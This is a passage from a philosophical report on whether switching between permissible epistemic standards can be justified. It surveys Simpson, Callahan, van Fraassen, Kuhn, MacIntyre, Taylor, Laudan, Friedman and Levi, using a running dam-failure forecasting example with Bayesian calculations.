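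Simpson also thinks Schoenfield's defence fails, though for a different reason from Ye's. If Ruth can judge Owen's standard only by her own, she has to regard it as a less accurate way of forming beliefs. We normally blame people for using methods we can see are inaccurate, and we don't blame them for doing what is permissible. So it is hard for her to keep saying that his standard is permissible.

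His solution is that a standard may be better for one person than for another. He compares standards to software and a person's cognitive abilities to the hardware it runs on. In his example, two detectives, Mars and Drew, have the same evidence about two suspects. Mars is 70 per cent confident that the first one did it, and Drew is 70 per cent confident that the second one did. Mars is very good at telling when witnesses are insincere, so she weighs each statement separately. Drew is bad at this but good at finding the story that makes sense of a lot of evidence, so she considers all the statements together. Both have a long record of solving cases in their own way. Mars can therefore say that each method is the most reliable one for the detective who uses it, without saying that either is better in itself.

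Ye objects that this won't help everyone. A person with perfect abilities of every kind would have no reason to favour one rational standard over another, and it would be strange if ordinary people could avoid arbitrariness when a perfect reasoner couldn't. But Simpson doesn't claim to defend every disagreement. He says people need some reason to think that their standards differ from the other person's and that their own suit their abilities. If they have none, he doesn't think they can carry on as before. He could say that two perfect reasoners who disagree aren't entitled to call each other rational and go on disagreeing.

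Simpson weakens his defence more by conceding that Mars may have to move towards Drew's opinion if she learns that Drew's record is as good as hers, and that the two may end up agreeing. His defence is therefore strongest when people know how well their own methods work but not how well the other person's do. Ruth and Owen have told each other all their reasons, so they may not be in that position.

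Simpson says he is defending differences between people, not necessarily a choice of standards for one person. *In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism* treats the gap between these as marginal, arguing that there are ways to convert a case of the first kind into one of the second. Simpson's detective example seems hard to convert in this way. Mars can't simply adopt Drew's method, because she lacks the talent that makes it work. Similarly, if Ruth relies on base rates because she can't judge arguments about soil well, it would be a mistake for her to switch to Owen's standards before she improves. It could be right to switch once she had learned to tell good arguments from bad, and to switch back if she later lost the skill. Simpson's account therefore supports a switch that follows a change in a person's abilities, but not one made at will.

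It may even settle the question from both standpoints. If Ruth switched without learning anything about soil, she could later compare how well she did with each method and find that the old one suited her better. But she would need a record of results. Detectives find out fairly often whether they were right, but the board lacks such a record because it has one dam and a forecast that covers fifty years.

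### Commitment

Li asked why people should keep to one rational standard when others are just as good. One possible answer is that they have committed themselves to it. Laura Frances Callahan defends this idea in *Epistemic Existentialism* (2021), arguing that what it is rational to believe on given evidence depends partly on a person's choices and active commitments, and not only on psychological features they happen to have. This is a form of voluntarism, the view that rationality limits what we may believe but leaves room for choice within those limits.

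Callahan draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on hard choices. Suppose you can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a teacher. If the two careers were exactly equally good for you, a slightly higher salary for teachers would settle it. Usually it doesn't, which suggests that neither career is better and that they aren't exactly equal. Chang calls such options "on a par", and holds that people can create a new reason for one by committing to it. *In Defense of Intrapersonal Permissivism* uses a similar argument about small improvements to suggest that the virtues of rival theories can be just as hard to compare for one person as they are between people. If so, Ye's choice between a simpler theory and a better-fitting one may be more like choosing a career than choosing a route home.

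Commitment seems a better source of authority than hair colour or habit. A promise can give someone a new reason to act, and a commitment to weigh evidence in a certain way might do something similar. Commitment also makes the choice seem less arbitrary, since a person who is committed to a way of reasoning is not leaving the choice to chance.

Callahan allows that what is rational for a person can change as their commitments change. So she can approve of Ruth's switch if Ruth has committed herself to trusting engineers more, but perhaps not if Ruth has merely drifted into it over some weeks. Callahan's view doesn't rule out repeated switching in principle. But someone who changed their mind about engineers every month would hardly count as committed, so in practice her view should allow much less repeated switching than Ye's does.

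It is less clear whether a commitment gives Ruth any reason to resist the next switch. If her old commitment still binds her, she violates it by making a new one, and the old standards regain some of the priority that this view was supposed to deny them. If she can release herself whenever she likes, it is hard to see how the commitment ever bound her. Promises to oneself raise the same puzzle, yet people seem to take some of them seriously.

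The objection about truth also applies here. A person who commits to a career can make it go better by working at it, but Ruth can't make alarming reports about sound dams rarer by committing to Owen's way of reading them. Her commitment might explain why it is reasonable for her to use one permissible standard consistently, but it gives her no reason to expect that standard to be more accurate than the one she gave up.

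## The view that the new standards can vindicate the switch afterwards

A commitment won't show Ruth that her new standards are more accurate than her old ones, but once she has them, she will think they are. People who have changed their outlook often say they couldn't see the point of the change beforehand but can see it now. Some philosophers think this later approval can vindicate a switch that nobody could have justified in advance.

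Defenders have worked out the view mainly for science, where whole communities seem to have changed their standards. Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists usually work within a paradigm, a shared body of theory, model solutions and standards for judging new work, and that a revolution replaces one paradigm with another. During a revolution, each side defends its paradigm by that paradigm's own criteria. Eighteenth-century chemists who thought that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston could explain why metals are more alike than their ores, because they held that all metals contain phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier and his followers, who thought that burning bodies take up oxygen, could explain why metals gain weight when heated in air. Each side could answer the question it considered more important. Kuhn thought such circular arguments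 could still persuade outsiders by showing them what working within the paradigm would be like, but couldn't compel anyone who declined to try it.

### Looking forward and looking back

So far, this is the same deadlock that Ruth faces. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, accepts much of Kuhn's account but denies that the two sides of a revolution are in the same position. *Stances, Voluntarism, Relativism*, by Kusch, explains the argument van Fraassen makes in *The Empirical Stance* (2002). People who hold the old theory find the new one absurd or even meaningless, while people who hold the new theory can make sense of the old one as part of the truth. Scientists have no way to justify the change before the revolution, when they understand only the old theory, but they can approve of it afterwards, when they understand both.

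One example is the move from Newton's mechanics to Einstein's. For Newton, a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, mv. In Einstein's special theory of relativity it is

mv / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. The Earth travels round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, and at that speed the two formulas differ by about five parts in a billion. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, Einstein's figure is about 2.3 times Newton's. A physicist who accepts Einstein's theory can therefore explain why Newton's formula worked so well for planets and cannonballs, and can say at what speeds it breaks down.

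The same physicist can find a confusion in the old theory. Van Fraassen thinks that revolutions often reveal ambiguities nobody had noticed. Newtonians didn't distinguish a body's proper mass, which is the same at every speed, from its inertial mass, which rises with speed if it means momentum divided by velocity. So the idea that mass depends on velocity struck them as absurd. Kindi (2011), in *The Challenge of Scientific Revolutions*, quotes a similar story that van Fraassen offers as typical of textbooks, in which Newton went beyond what experience had shown him and Einstein removed the additions. Both sides could accept the rule that theories must rest on experience, but they disagreed about what it required.

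Newtonians could not give a matching account of Einstein's theory. They assumed that whether two events happen at the same time doesn't depend on the observer. In *Reply to Chakravartty, Jauernig, and McMullin*, van Fraassen (2004) lists the denial of this assumption among the ideas that were absurd relative to the theories they replaced. He also lists Newton's law of gravitation, because it connects distant events instantly with nothing passing between them.

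### Why the choice is not an ordinary decision

Physicists in 1905 could have tried to choose between the theories by expected value, as standard decision theory recommends. But those who thought relativity absurd would have given it a probability of 0, so no finite value could have made it worth adopting, and those who thought it meaningless could not have given it a probability at all. After converting, they could have done the same calculation and found that it favoured relativity. Van Fraassen objects, in a passage that Kindi quotes, that the calculation uses the probabilities and values a person has before the decision, which are "the embattled factors at that point".

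Ruth's case is less extreme. At 0.02 she understood Owen's prior and could work out an expected loss for it. But to do so she needed a probability of failure, which she and Owen disagreed about.

Van Fraassen considers the advice to choose whichever policy your prior opinion gives the best chance of success. He objects that nobody who followed it could ever repudiate part of that opinion, and that for everyone else it just means "be rational". He agrees, though, that people can't rationally adopt a policy while saying that an available rival is much more likely to succeed. So Ruth can't keep her old opinion of engineers and decide to weigh their reports as Owen does. Her old opinion has to loosen first, and van Fraassen needs to explain how that could happen without her being irrational.

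### Rationality as permission

Van Fraassen starts with a less demanding account of rationality. On his version of voluntarism, its principles are those of deductive logic, probability theory and practical reasoning from ends to means. People are irrational only if they sabotage themselves by their own lights, for instance by holding credences that guarantee them a loss. Anything else is permissible, and he has described rationality as "bridled irrationality". Kusch traces the argument to James's two aims, since logic and probability theory don't determine how to balance them.

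Within these limits, people are guided by a stance, a cluster of values, attitudes and policies that may include some beliefs. Van Fraassen's main example is his own empiricism, which he thinks consists in admiring empirical science and having little patience with explanations that postulate something behind what we observe. He thinks it can't consist in the doctrine that experience is our only source of information. Empiricists hold that every factual claim deserves a fair test, and the denial of that doctrine is a factual claim, so they couldn't use the doctrine to dismiss their opponents. Chakravartty (2004), in *Stance relativism*, takes a stance to be a strategy for producing factual beliefs, and says the strategy itself is neither true nor false. Ruth's "trust base rates over theoretical arguments" would count as part of a stance.

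Lipton, in *Epistemic Options*, thinks that scientific revolutions support voluntarism more than they threaten it. Kuhn later argued that scientists share values such as accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, but that these values are imprecise and people weigh them differently. Some scientists take a chance on a promising new theory while others stay with an old one that has had more successes, and both can be rational. This division also reduces the community's risk of relying on the wrong theory. If rational people do differ like this, rationality doesn't require a single policy.

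But Lipton finds it hard to say when two people have different policies, because they might instead have different background beliefs or apply one vague policy differently. Ruth's switch, for example, could be described as a change of policy, from trusting base rates to trusting engineers, or as a change of belief about how many sound dams get an alarming report. If it was a change of belief, voluntarism about stances doesn't obviously cover it, because how often engineers raise false alarms is a factual matter and not up to her.

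Permission is also not enough to explain the change, because a person may be permitted to hold either of two stances and still have no way of getting from one to the other. Van Fraassen asks how someone's commitment to a policy could allow a change in what makes it that policy.

### What carries a person across

To fill this gap, van Fraassen turns to Jean-Paul Sartre's theory of emotion. According to Sartre, when people can't cope with a situation by acting on it, emotion may change how the situation looks to them. Someone who becomes angry starts to see another person's behaviour as unjust and deserving a hostile response, and the anger and this new way of seeing are a single event.

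Van Fraassen illustrates this with Franz Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, in which Gregor Samsa wakes up as a gigantic insect. His family try to go on treating the insect as Gregor, and their life becomes unbearable. Then his sister breaks down, and the family come to see the creature as a mere insect that they must get rid of. Van Fraassen says that no reasoning could have taken the father from "This is my son, who is ill" to that conclusion, and that he could reach it only through his daughter's despair and his own anger. Yet van Fraassen asks how, in retrospect, we can deny that the father's decision was rational.

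Readers of the story can deny it quite easily. Kafka tells most of the story from Gregor's point of view, and Gregor still thinks like Gregor, follows the family's conversations and dies remembering them with love. The family feel relieved afterwards and start to plan a better life. Their relief shows that people can fully approve of their own change of view even when they are wrong about something terrible.

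Kindi argues that emotion at most explains why scientists change their minds and doesn't justify the change. Scientists don't control these emotions or use them as reasons. Sartre compared emotion to magic and called the behaviour that follows from it irrational, so it is strange for van Fraassen to draw on him when defending the rationality of science. Van Fraassen does say that he doesn't accept Sartre's whole theory.

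She also reports a historical objection by Ernan McMullin, who finds no point in Galileo's work on mechanics where progress stalled because the next step seemed absurd. Galileo advanced gradually and never had to choose between two well-defined alternatives. The same doubt arises about Einstein. In 1901, four years before special relativity, Walter Kaufmann reported that the apparent mass of fast electrons rose with their speed, and physicists argued about his results without finding them unintelligible.

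In his reply to McMullin, van Fraassen concedes that his despairing scientists were "a literary conceit". He says the logical relation between the theories is what matters, and the people involved need not have understood it. By "emotion" he means only whatever changes the decision from the person's side, a role that actual human feelings only sometimes fill. In his *Précis* of the book, he says that anything we put in that role will fit Sartre's account.

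This deals with the historical objection, but only by making the idea of emotion nearly empty. If anything that changes the decision from the person's side counts as emotion, so does a belief pill. In *Being moved by a way the world is not*, Jones (2009) gives the idea more content by arguing that people who respond to a description of the world with emotional approval show that they take themselves to have a reason to take it seriously, even if they are convinced it is false. Ruth might admire the engineer's argument well before she believes its conclusion. That would explain why she keeps thinking about it, though she could admire a bad argument in the same way.

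Van Fraassen also suggests that people can come to consider a new theory by seeing parts of the old one as optional, since the observations that confirm the old theory also show how far it goes beyond them. Lipton finds this interesting but doesn't think it solves the problem. If the new theory makes no sense to people who hold the old one, learning that the old one is optional won't help them understand it. If they understand it but have no motive to pursue it, he prefers Kuhn's explanation that the old theory keeps failing at problems it was supposed to solve until some scientists try something else.

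### The rightful successor

Since almost anything could lead a person to switch, van Fraassen needs some other way to tell good changes from bad ones, and he looks for it in what people can say afterwards. The *Précis* calls this "the problem of royal succession in science": how do people who hold the new view show that it is the rightful heir to the old one?

The chief condition is that the new theory should "explain and preserve the successes of the old theory", as Kindi quotes him. Einstein's theory meets this condition because Newton's formula follows from it as a close approximation at low speeds. The ambiguity in "mass" and the story about Newton's additions also help present the new theory as a correction of the old one.

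Not every famous revolution meets the condition so well. Kuhn pointed out that when chemists gave up phlogiston, they also gave up its explanation of why metals are alike, and Lavoisier had no other explanation to offer. Most people would still call oxygen chemistry the rightful successor, so a successor must be allowed to lose something. An empiricist like van Fraassen could say that only successful predictions have to survive. But phlogiston chemists valued the explanation, and the people deciding that it doesn't matter have already switched.

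### Whether approval afterwards is too cheap

Coherent credences endorse themselves on any strictly proper score, so people who switch to new coherent credences will approve of the result, whatever they switched to and however it happened. If that approval were enough to vindicate a switch, it would vindicate the switches of someone who joined a cult, someone who took a pill and the board member who had the bad dream. Kindi similarly objects that van Fraassen's permissive idea of rationality would allow any move that didn't lead to incoherent beliefs. Kuhn's critics wanted assurance that the new paradigm was better than the old one, and learning that adopting it was one of many permissible moves doesn't give them that.

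The succession condition is meant to require more than approval, and it does exclude some cases. Suppose a man joins a healing cult that denies that bacteria cause disease. He used to predict which infections antibiotics would cure, and he was usually right. If the cult's doctrine gives him no way to predict which patients will recover, he has lost a success of his old view. He may say that he was blind then, but this dismisses the success without explaining it.

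A more careful cult would pass this test. Suppose its members accept all of ordinary science and medicine, but add that their leader will judge everyone after death. Their checkable predictions are the same as before, so they preserve every success of the old view and can explain those successes just as everyone else does. The board member with the bad dream could pass similarly by adopting the rule "trust base rates unless I have dreamt about the dam".

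Ruth's switch also meets the succession condition, and so would switching back. By her new standards, only about one dam in eighty gets an alarming report, and for the rest her old and new credences nearly agree. So with her new credence of 0.40, Ruth can say that her old standards were nearly right about 79 dams in 80, and can explain why trusting base rates served her so well. But when her credence was 0.02, she could have said something similar about Owen. By her old standards, three dams in four would get no alarming report, and on those dams she and Owen would nearly agree. By either set of standards, the other looks like a good approximation that fails in certain cases, whereas Newtonians could not treat relativity this way. Ruth's case therefore lacks van Fraassen's asymmetry, and the succession condition does not favour her later verdict over her earlier one.

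One could strengthen the condition by requiring the new view to go beyond the old one in a testable way. Einstein's formula agrees with Newton's at low speeds but differs from it at high speeds, where experiments have confirmed it. The careful cult has nothing comparable. But then much of the vindication comes from experiments that a Newtonian could also have accepted as a fair test, not from people's approval of relativity once they believed it.

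Van Fraassen might not mind if some cults pass. He compares becoming an empiricist to converting to a religion or an ideology, and he claims only that such changes can be rational, not that they always bring people closer to the truth. This defence would entitle Ruth to keep her new standards, but it wouldn't show that she was right to want them.

Switches that people can foresee raise a further difficulty for van Fraassen, because he also proposed the reflection principle. As Baumann (2011) explains in *Empiricism, Stances and the Problem of Voluntarism*, van Fraassen regards following the principle as a commitment to one's future view. His version would require Ruth to adopt a credence of 0.40 in advance, even if a pill were the cause of the change. Physicists before a revolution avoid this problem because they can't foresee their credences in a theory they don't yet understand, but Ruth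 can foresee hers.

### Having a stance without reasons for it

Baumann thinks that voluntarism about stances is irrational even after the switch. He compares saying "I am an empiricist, but I have no reason connected with truth to be one" to G. E. Moore's paradoxical remark "It is raining, but I don't believe it", which could be true but which nobody can sensibly assert. Empiricism is supposed to guide inquiry, so adopting it without such a reason would be like wanting to make an omelette and breaking eggs, but denying that the two are connected. Baumann grants that practical interests help to decide how much errors matter compared with missed truths, but he doesn't think practical interests alone are enough.

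The objection works well against a person who adopts a stance at will and knows it, but less well against someone looking back on a switch. At 0.40, Ruth gives a reason to trust the engineer. She says that alarming reports about sound dams are rare, which is directly relevant to whether this dam will fail. She doesn't have a reason that she would have accepted before the switch. She can admit this without paradox, but it brings back Kuhn's circle, since she acquired her reason as part of the switch.

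### Relativism

Chakravartty argues that van Fraassen's position is a form of relativism, because it makes a stance correct only from the perspective of some stance. He thinks most people will find van Fraassen's standard of rationality too low. A person can consistently reason counter-inductively, for example by growing more confident that the next dam will fail each time a similar dam proves sound. Someone who switched to this policy could stay coherent and would approve of the switch afterwards. Chakravartty suggests adding to the standard the kinds of inductive reasoning that both parties to a dispute already accept, which would exclude the counter-inductivist but leave most serious disputes open.

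In those disputes, he says, the only way to make progress is to show that an opponent's stance is incoherent by the opponent's own standards. Van Fraassen can't do this to metaphysicians, the philosophers he most wants to criticise, because he grants that their stance is coherent. *A puzzle about voluntarism about rational epistemic stances* (Chakravartty 2011) presents the difficulty as an apparently irresolvable mystery about the grounds on which anyone chooses a basic stance. Chakravartty thinks scientific inquiry pushes people towards agreement about stances, but philosophical inquiry doesn't.

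Kusch agrees that the position is relativist but considers this relativism harmless. It rules out a neutral ranking of stances, but it doesn't imply that all stances are equally good, since people can still rank them by their own values. They can also argue with someone who holds a different stance, by showing that one of that person's commitments fits badly with the rest or with something both sides accept. Kusch would go further than van Fraassen and treat even consistency as a value that other values may sometimes outweigh. That would make later approval even easier, because a convert with contradictory beliefs could say that the contradiction was worth it.

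Van Fraassen replies that if this is relativism, it is not a "debilitating" kind, because admitting that other people have other values doesn't oblige anyone to give up their own. He adds that he shares a good deal with the metaphysicians he criticises. They also think that philosophers should say something informative, acknowledge their subjective preferences and use methods that suit their goals, so he can appeal to these shared standards when he argues against metaphysicians.

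The Greeks and Romans accepted slavery, and van Fraassen says that people have since gained a moral insight. He imagines his critic Anja Jauernig asking how anyone can tell that this change was an insight and not an error. He answers that calling it an insight expresses his own values, and that he couldn't report what happened, as he sees it, without expressing them.

This seems right, and hardly anyone would stop condemning slavery just because the condemnation relies on their present values. But people in a society that had recently adopted slavery could also describe their change as an insight. Van Fraassen trusts the modern verdict because he holds it, and the fact that it came later would not by itself give him a reason to trust it. Likewise, Ruth judges by her new standards because they are now hers, just as she once judged by her old ones.

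## The view that the switch can be judged by what both sets accept

Ruth's old and new standards agree about most things, including how often dams fail and how worrying seepage is. They differ only on how often sound dams get alarming reports. Some philosophers hope that what two sets of standards share can show whether switching between them was an improvement. If so, nobody would have to choose whether to judge the switch by the old standards or the new ones.

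### Crises and their explanation

MacIntyre, in *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science* (1977), starts with people whose understanding of their own situation suddenly fails. A man believes that his colleagues value him, and then his employer fires him. A club blackballs a candidate who thought all its members were his close friends. Lutz (2019), in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, explains that correcting the mistaken belief is only the first step out of such a crisis, because these people also need to recover trust in their own judgment. MacIntyre later listed three things they must do: solve the problem that caused the crisis, explain why their old view was open to that kind of failure, and fit both into the larger story they tell about themselves. Suppose the fired man realises that nobody at his firm ever gave anyone bad news directly.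 This explains the dismissal and why he mistook politeness for esteem, and it agrees with most of what he remembers.

MacIntyre doesn't think the new view should count as final. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, the heroine finds that she has misjudged her friend Harriet's social position, accepts Mr Knightley's opinion instead and never wonders whether that might be wrong too. MacIntyre prefers Hamlet, whose crisis calls the standards of truth and rationality themselves into question. Corfield (2006), in *More about MacIntyre*, quotes a passage in which MacIntyre says that people can claim at most that a new view is "the best account which anyone has been able to give so far".

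MacIntyre also applies the idea to whole traditions of thought. He holds that standards of rationality always belong to some tradition, but that people can still discover that another tradition is rationally superior to their own. In *Thomist or Relativist?*, Grant describes how. People must first repeatedly fail to solve problems that count as problems by their own standards. Then they must learn the rival tradition from the inside. They are justified in moving to it if it explains why their old tradition generated those problems, overcomes them, and isn't in a crisis of its own. Grant points out that this requires no neutral standard, because people recognise the problems by their old standards and explain and overcome them by their new ones.

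This is more demanding than van Fraassen's condition that a new theory should preserve the old one's successes, because the new view must also explain failures that people admitted before they switched. The careful cult fails this test because the claim that its leader judges everyone after death doesn't explain any medical problem its members had left unsolved.

Ruth's switch doesn't pass either, as the story stands, because she had never gone wrong by relying on base rates. But suppose that three other dams in the region had received alarming reports, that Ruth gave each a 0.02 probability of failing, and that all three failed. If the failures were independent, her old standards gave this result a probability of eight in a million, so she can see that something is wrong before she starts to trust engineers more. Owen's standards gave it a probability of about one in sixteen. They also explain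 how the record misled her. Owen would expect eight failures among 800 dams, four of them among the ten with alarming reports. Ruth was right that very few dams fail, but a record of all 800 would hardly reflect the high failure rate among those ten.

If Ruth later went back to her old standards, she would have no similar failure of Owen's to explain, so the test favours her original switch over a switch back. But this result depends on the three dams being the only ones in the region with such reports. If there had been 150 such dams, her old standards would have led her to expect three failures.

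MacIntyre's test gives no answer when neither side has a problem that the other can solve. He describes someone in Ireland in 1700 who belongs to both the native Irish and the English settler communities. The settlers could see taking a piece of common land as the first acquisition of something nobody owned, while the Irish saw it as the seizure of something that could never become private property. Corfield discusses a similar case in mathematics, in which a Chinese scholar in 1600 who knows the classical Chinese texts learns Euclid's geometry from Jesuit missionaries. Mathematicians today could translate both into the language of set theory and check every proof and calculation. But they couldn't use the translation to decide which results had been worth proving, so what the two traditions share would not be enough to judge a switch between them.

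### Comparing the two directions

Taylor, in *Explanation and Practical Reason*, builds on MacIntyre's idea. He thinks people become sceptical about deep disagreements because they look for "criteria", considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to show which side is right. In a deep dispute, the considerations both sides accept seem too weak to decide it, and one side rejects any that would. Taylor suggests comparing the moves between the positions instead. If a move from X to Y makes sense to people as a gain in understanding but a move from Y to X doesn't, they have a reason to prefer Y.

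He describes three ways of arguing for this. One resembles MacIntyre's test. Renaissance followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves unless something is moving it, so they looked in vain for whatever kept pushing a cannonball after it left the cannon. Galileo and his successors held that continued motion doesn't need a mover. They could explain the cannonball's motion and why the Aristotelians had struggled with it, but the Aristotelians couldn't similarly explain Galileo's difficulties.

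A second kind of argument applies when the old view has no problem that its supporters recognise. In the older science of nature, Taylor says, understanding the world meant finding one's proper place in a meaningful order, and being able to predict and control things was no great sign of success. But the older science also implied that practical tinkering would never lead to an exact and general body of knowledge, which it later did. Taylor thinks a debate between the older science and modern science would have been a stand-off before either had produced any results. Once modern science had produced results, including new technology, the older science couldn't account for them. Nor, he argues, could its supporters dismiss them as irrelevant, because all human beings recognise some link between understanding a thing and being able to deal with it.

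Taylor finds something similar in the history of punishment. In 1757, crowds in Paris watched Robert-François Damiens die under torture for trying to kill the king of France, which counted as parricide. They already thought pain was bad, but they also believed that a terrible crime had upset the order of the cosmos and that a terrible punishment would restore it. People who stop believing in this order keep their old reason against causing pain but lose the reason that outweighed it, so they can reject such punishments without adopting an entirely new principle.

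His third kind of argument starts from the change of view itself. Someone walks into a classroom, seems to see a pink elephant with yellow spots, looks again more carefully and sees that it is there. They trust the second look more than the first, although what it shows them is less probable, because looking carefully is a way of removing errors. Similarly, Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can love and resent the same person. When he sees that this assumption is false, he can be confident that his new view of his feelings is better than the old one.

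Ruth's switch might be like Joe's if she had reached 0.02 by confusing the failure rate of all dams with the failure rate of dams that get alarming reports. She could then recognise the mistake by either set of standards. But correcting it would only give her a reason to stop relying on the overall rate. To reach 0.40, she would also need a reason to think that false alarms are as rare as Owen believes. Taylor allows for this, since he claims only that such arguments show that one position is better than another, not that the better one is correct.

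Converts of all kinds describe their old views as confused, which is a problem for this third argument. Joe's case is persuasive because most people, whatever they think of Anne, agree that love and resentment are compatible. But if a cult member says that his former trust in antibiotics was confused, only other members will agree.

Levy is more critical in *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability*. He thinks the appeal to what all human beings recognise may succeed in Taylor's own example but cannot be generalised, and that the evidence from transitions is compatible with thoroughgoing relativism. A relativist could accept the whole Galileo story and add that people find it convincing because they now care about control. Taylor can reply that the older thinkers had predicted that practical knowledge would stay limited, and were wrong by their own standards. This seems a good answer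 where such a prediction was made, but many disputes about standards lack one. Taylor himself accepts that reason may be unable to settle some disputes between very different cultures, and mentions how little outsiders understand about Aztec human sacrifice, but he denies that anyone can know this without trying to settle them.

### Changing one part at a time

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan argued in *Science and Values* (1984) that scientists can revise their aims, their methods for pursuing those aims and their factual theories about the world, each in the light of the other two. He therefore rejected the picture used in this report so far, in which the old and new standards are compared as complete packages.

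Drug trials are an example of a change in method. Doctors wanted to know which drugs work. When they learned that patients often improve merely because they expect to, they had a reason to give some patients a dummy pill without telling them. When they learned that a doctor's expectations can also affect the results, they had a reason not to tell the doctors which patients got the dummy pill either. They rejected evidence that they would once have accepted, but their aim hadn't changed, and that aim and the new facts together justified the stricter rule. Aims can change as well. Many natural philosophers in the eighteenth century said that science should avoid speculating about things nobody can observe, but some of the theories they valued were about invisible fluids. They could remove the conflict by giving up the theories or by relaxing the aim.

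Laudan's account fits Ruth's norm well. "Trust base rates over theoretical arguments" is a method, and she presumably adopted it because she wants accurate forecasts. If she found that forecasters who follow it do badly on dams with alarming reports, her own aim would give her a reason to change it.

McMullin, in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, gives some historical support to the idea that usually only some of the standards change. When physicists discovered X-rays, they had to rethink how they used some laboratory equipment, but they kept their electromagnetic theory and their ways of testing theories. The move from phlogiston to oxygen was a deeper change, but chemists on both sides still judged theories in much the same way. In the revolution from Copernicus to Newton, by contrast, the two sides disagreed about how to settle their dispute. Galileo's followers used measurement,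 mathematics and idealised cases in ways that Aristotelians considered illegitimate. Even then, the change took about a century and a half, long enough for people to revise their methods gradually.

But people who share their methods can still weigh them differently. Doppelt (2006), in *Scientific Revolutions*, describes a moderate reading of Kuhn in which the two sides share many data, problems and even standards, and offer each other good reasons, but neither side's reasons compel the other to change. Ruth and Owen were in this position at the start.

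McMullin also observes that Laudan sets no limit on how far standards might drift. Suppose Ruth came to trust engineers a little more each year for twenty years, each time for a reason she accepted then. Every change would have been reasonable by her standards at the time, but her final standards might still be unreasonable by those she held in the first year. Laudan can say that the later changes rested on things she had learned in the meantime. That is a good defence if she learned them from evidence, but a weaker one if some of her reasons came from earlier changes in how she weighed evidence.

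### Continuity between frameworks

The philosopher Michael Friedman, in *Dynamics of Reason* (2001), asks how scientists can have good reasons to take a new framework seriously before they have adopted it. As Kindi explains, Friedman agrees with van Fraassen that scientists can easily approve of the framework after they adopt it. He gives three conditions. The old framework should hold approximately as a special case of the new one. The new concepts should develop out of the old ones by a series of natural steps. And a philosophical discussion that both sides can follow should guide these steps and help define which ones are reasonable.

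Friedman's best example is relativity. By the time Einstein proposed it, mathematicians had developed geometries that differ from Euclid's, physicists had found that the speed of light doesn't vary as they expected, and philosophers had spent decades arguing about what makes a geometry true of the world. Physicists trained on Newton therefore had some way to understand what Einstein was suggesting and why it might be worth considering. Friedman requires only that the theory become a "live option" for them, not that they agree it is right.

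Kindi asks why philosophy, rather than some other discipline or science itself, should open up new possibilities. She also finds it hard to see where the continuity lies if the old and new concepts are as different as Friedman, following Kuhn, accepts. Her main objection is that Friedman assumes science has progressed rationally through its revolutions and then explains how this was possible, whereas Kuhn's readers wanted someone to show that it was rational.

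Friedman's conditions also do little to help Ruth. Owen's standards were a live option for her from the beginning, since she understood his prior and knew exactly how it differed from hers. Her standards are just as live an option for him. This kind of continuity explains how people can move from one set of standards to another without a leap, but it doesn't settle which set they should adopt when they could move as easily in either direction.

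### Retreating to common ground

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a procedure for people in Ruth's position. When two people disagree and want to settle the matter without either assuming what the other disputes, they can temporarily set aside the contested beliefs and inquire from what they still share. When they disagree about credences, they can suspend judgment by treating both credences and every value in between as open.

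Ruth and Owen would then adopt the range from 0.02 to 0.40 and look for evidence about the one figure they dispute. They might search an archive for engineers' reports from fifty years ago on dams now known to have held. If there were 200 such dams, Ruth would expect about fifty alarming reports on her original prior, and Owen would expect one or two on his. Both can tell beforehand which findings would count against their own prior. They can agree that the search is worth making without either accepting the other's view of engineers.

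Levi thought that a person needs a reason beyond mere disagreement to give up something they are sure of, for instance that it has led them into a contradiction, or that a rival theory would explain so much that it deserves a hearing without prejudice. So Ruth must first judge that Owen's view deserves such a hearing, and she has only her old standards to judge this by. If she considered him a crank, she would see no reason to go to the archive.

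### Putting weights on rival standards

A person can also compare two sets of standards without setting either aside, by treating them as rival hypotheses and putting a weight on each. Call Ruth's original standards A and Owen's B. Suppose she has read the report and puts a weight of 0.95 on A and 0.05 on B. She then finds ten independent questions about other structures that have since been settled. For each question, the probability of what happened was 0.5 under A and 0.8 under B.

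The probability of all ten answers is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, according to A and 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, according to B. The ratio between these, called the likelihood ratio, is

(0.8/0.5)¹⁰ = 1.6¹⁰ ≈ 110.

By Bayes' theorem, Ruth multiplies her odds on B by this ratio. They were 0.05 to 0.95, or 1 to 19, and become about 110 to 19. Her weight on B is now

110/(110 + 19) ≈ 0.85.

If she averages 0.02 and 0.40 using these weights, her credence about the dam rises from about 0.04 to about 0.34. A colleague who started with the weights reversed would go from about 0.38 to just under 0.40. Their credences started far apart and are now close because both people could see how well each set of standards had predicted the answers.

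This was an unusually good run for B, because even if B is right, outcomes with a probability of 0.8 under B should fail to happen about one time in five. With eight successes and two failures, the ratio would be only 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or about 6.9, and the weight on B would rise to about 0.27.

It also matters when Ruth set the weights. Her original prior gave an alarming report about this dam a probability of 0.25, and Owen's gave it only 0.0125, so the report's arrival is evidence against B by a factor of 20. If she had put 0.05 on B before the report arrived, her weight on B after the report and the ten questions would be about 0.22, and her credence that the dam will fail would be about 0.11. The report counts against Owen's way of reading it, even though he finds it so alarming, because he thought such reports were very rare.

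The method fails if Ruth starts with no weight on B, because any ratio multiplied by zero is zero. Even if she gave B only one chance in a million, thirty successes in a row would make it more probable than A. But people may give a rival no weight because they think it absurd or because they have never thought of it, as nobody in 1800 could have thought of the standards of modern particle physics.

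It also fails if A and B lead people to disagree about which questions are a fair test. Suppose the first ten questions were about bridges and cracks, where engineers' arguments do well. Owen considers them typical. Ruth says they have little to do with a forecast about a dam over fifty years, and proposes ten others on which A gave the actual answer 0.8 and B gave it 0.5. Her new weight on B then depends on which questions the board admits:

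| Questions admitted | Likelihood ratio for B over A | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|
| The first ten | 110 | 0.85 |
| The other ten | 1/110 | 0.0005 |
| All twenty | 1 | 0.05 |

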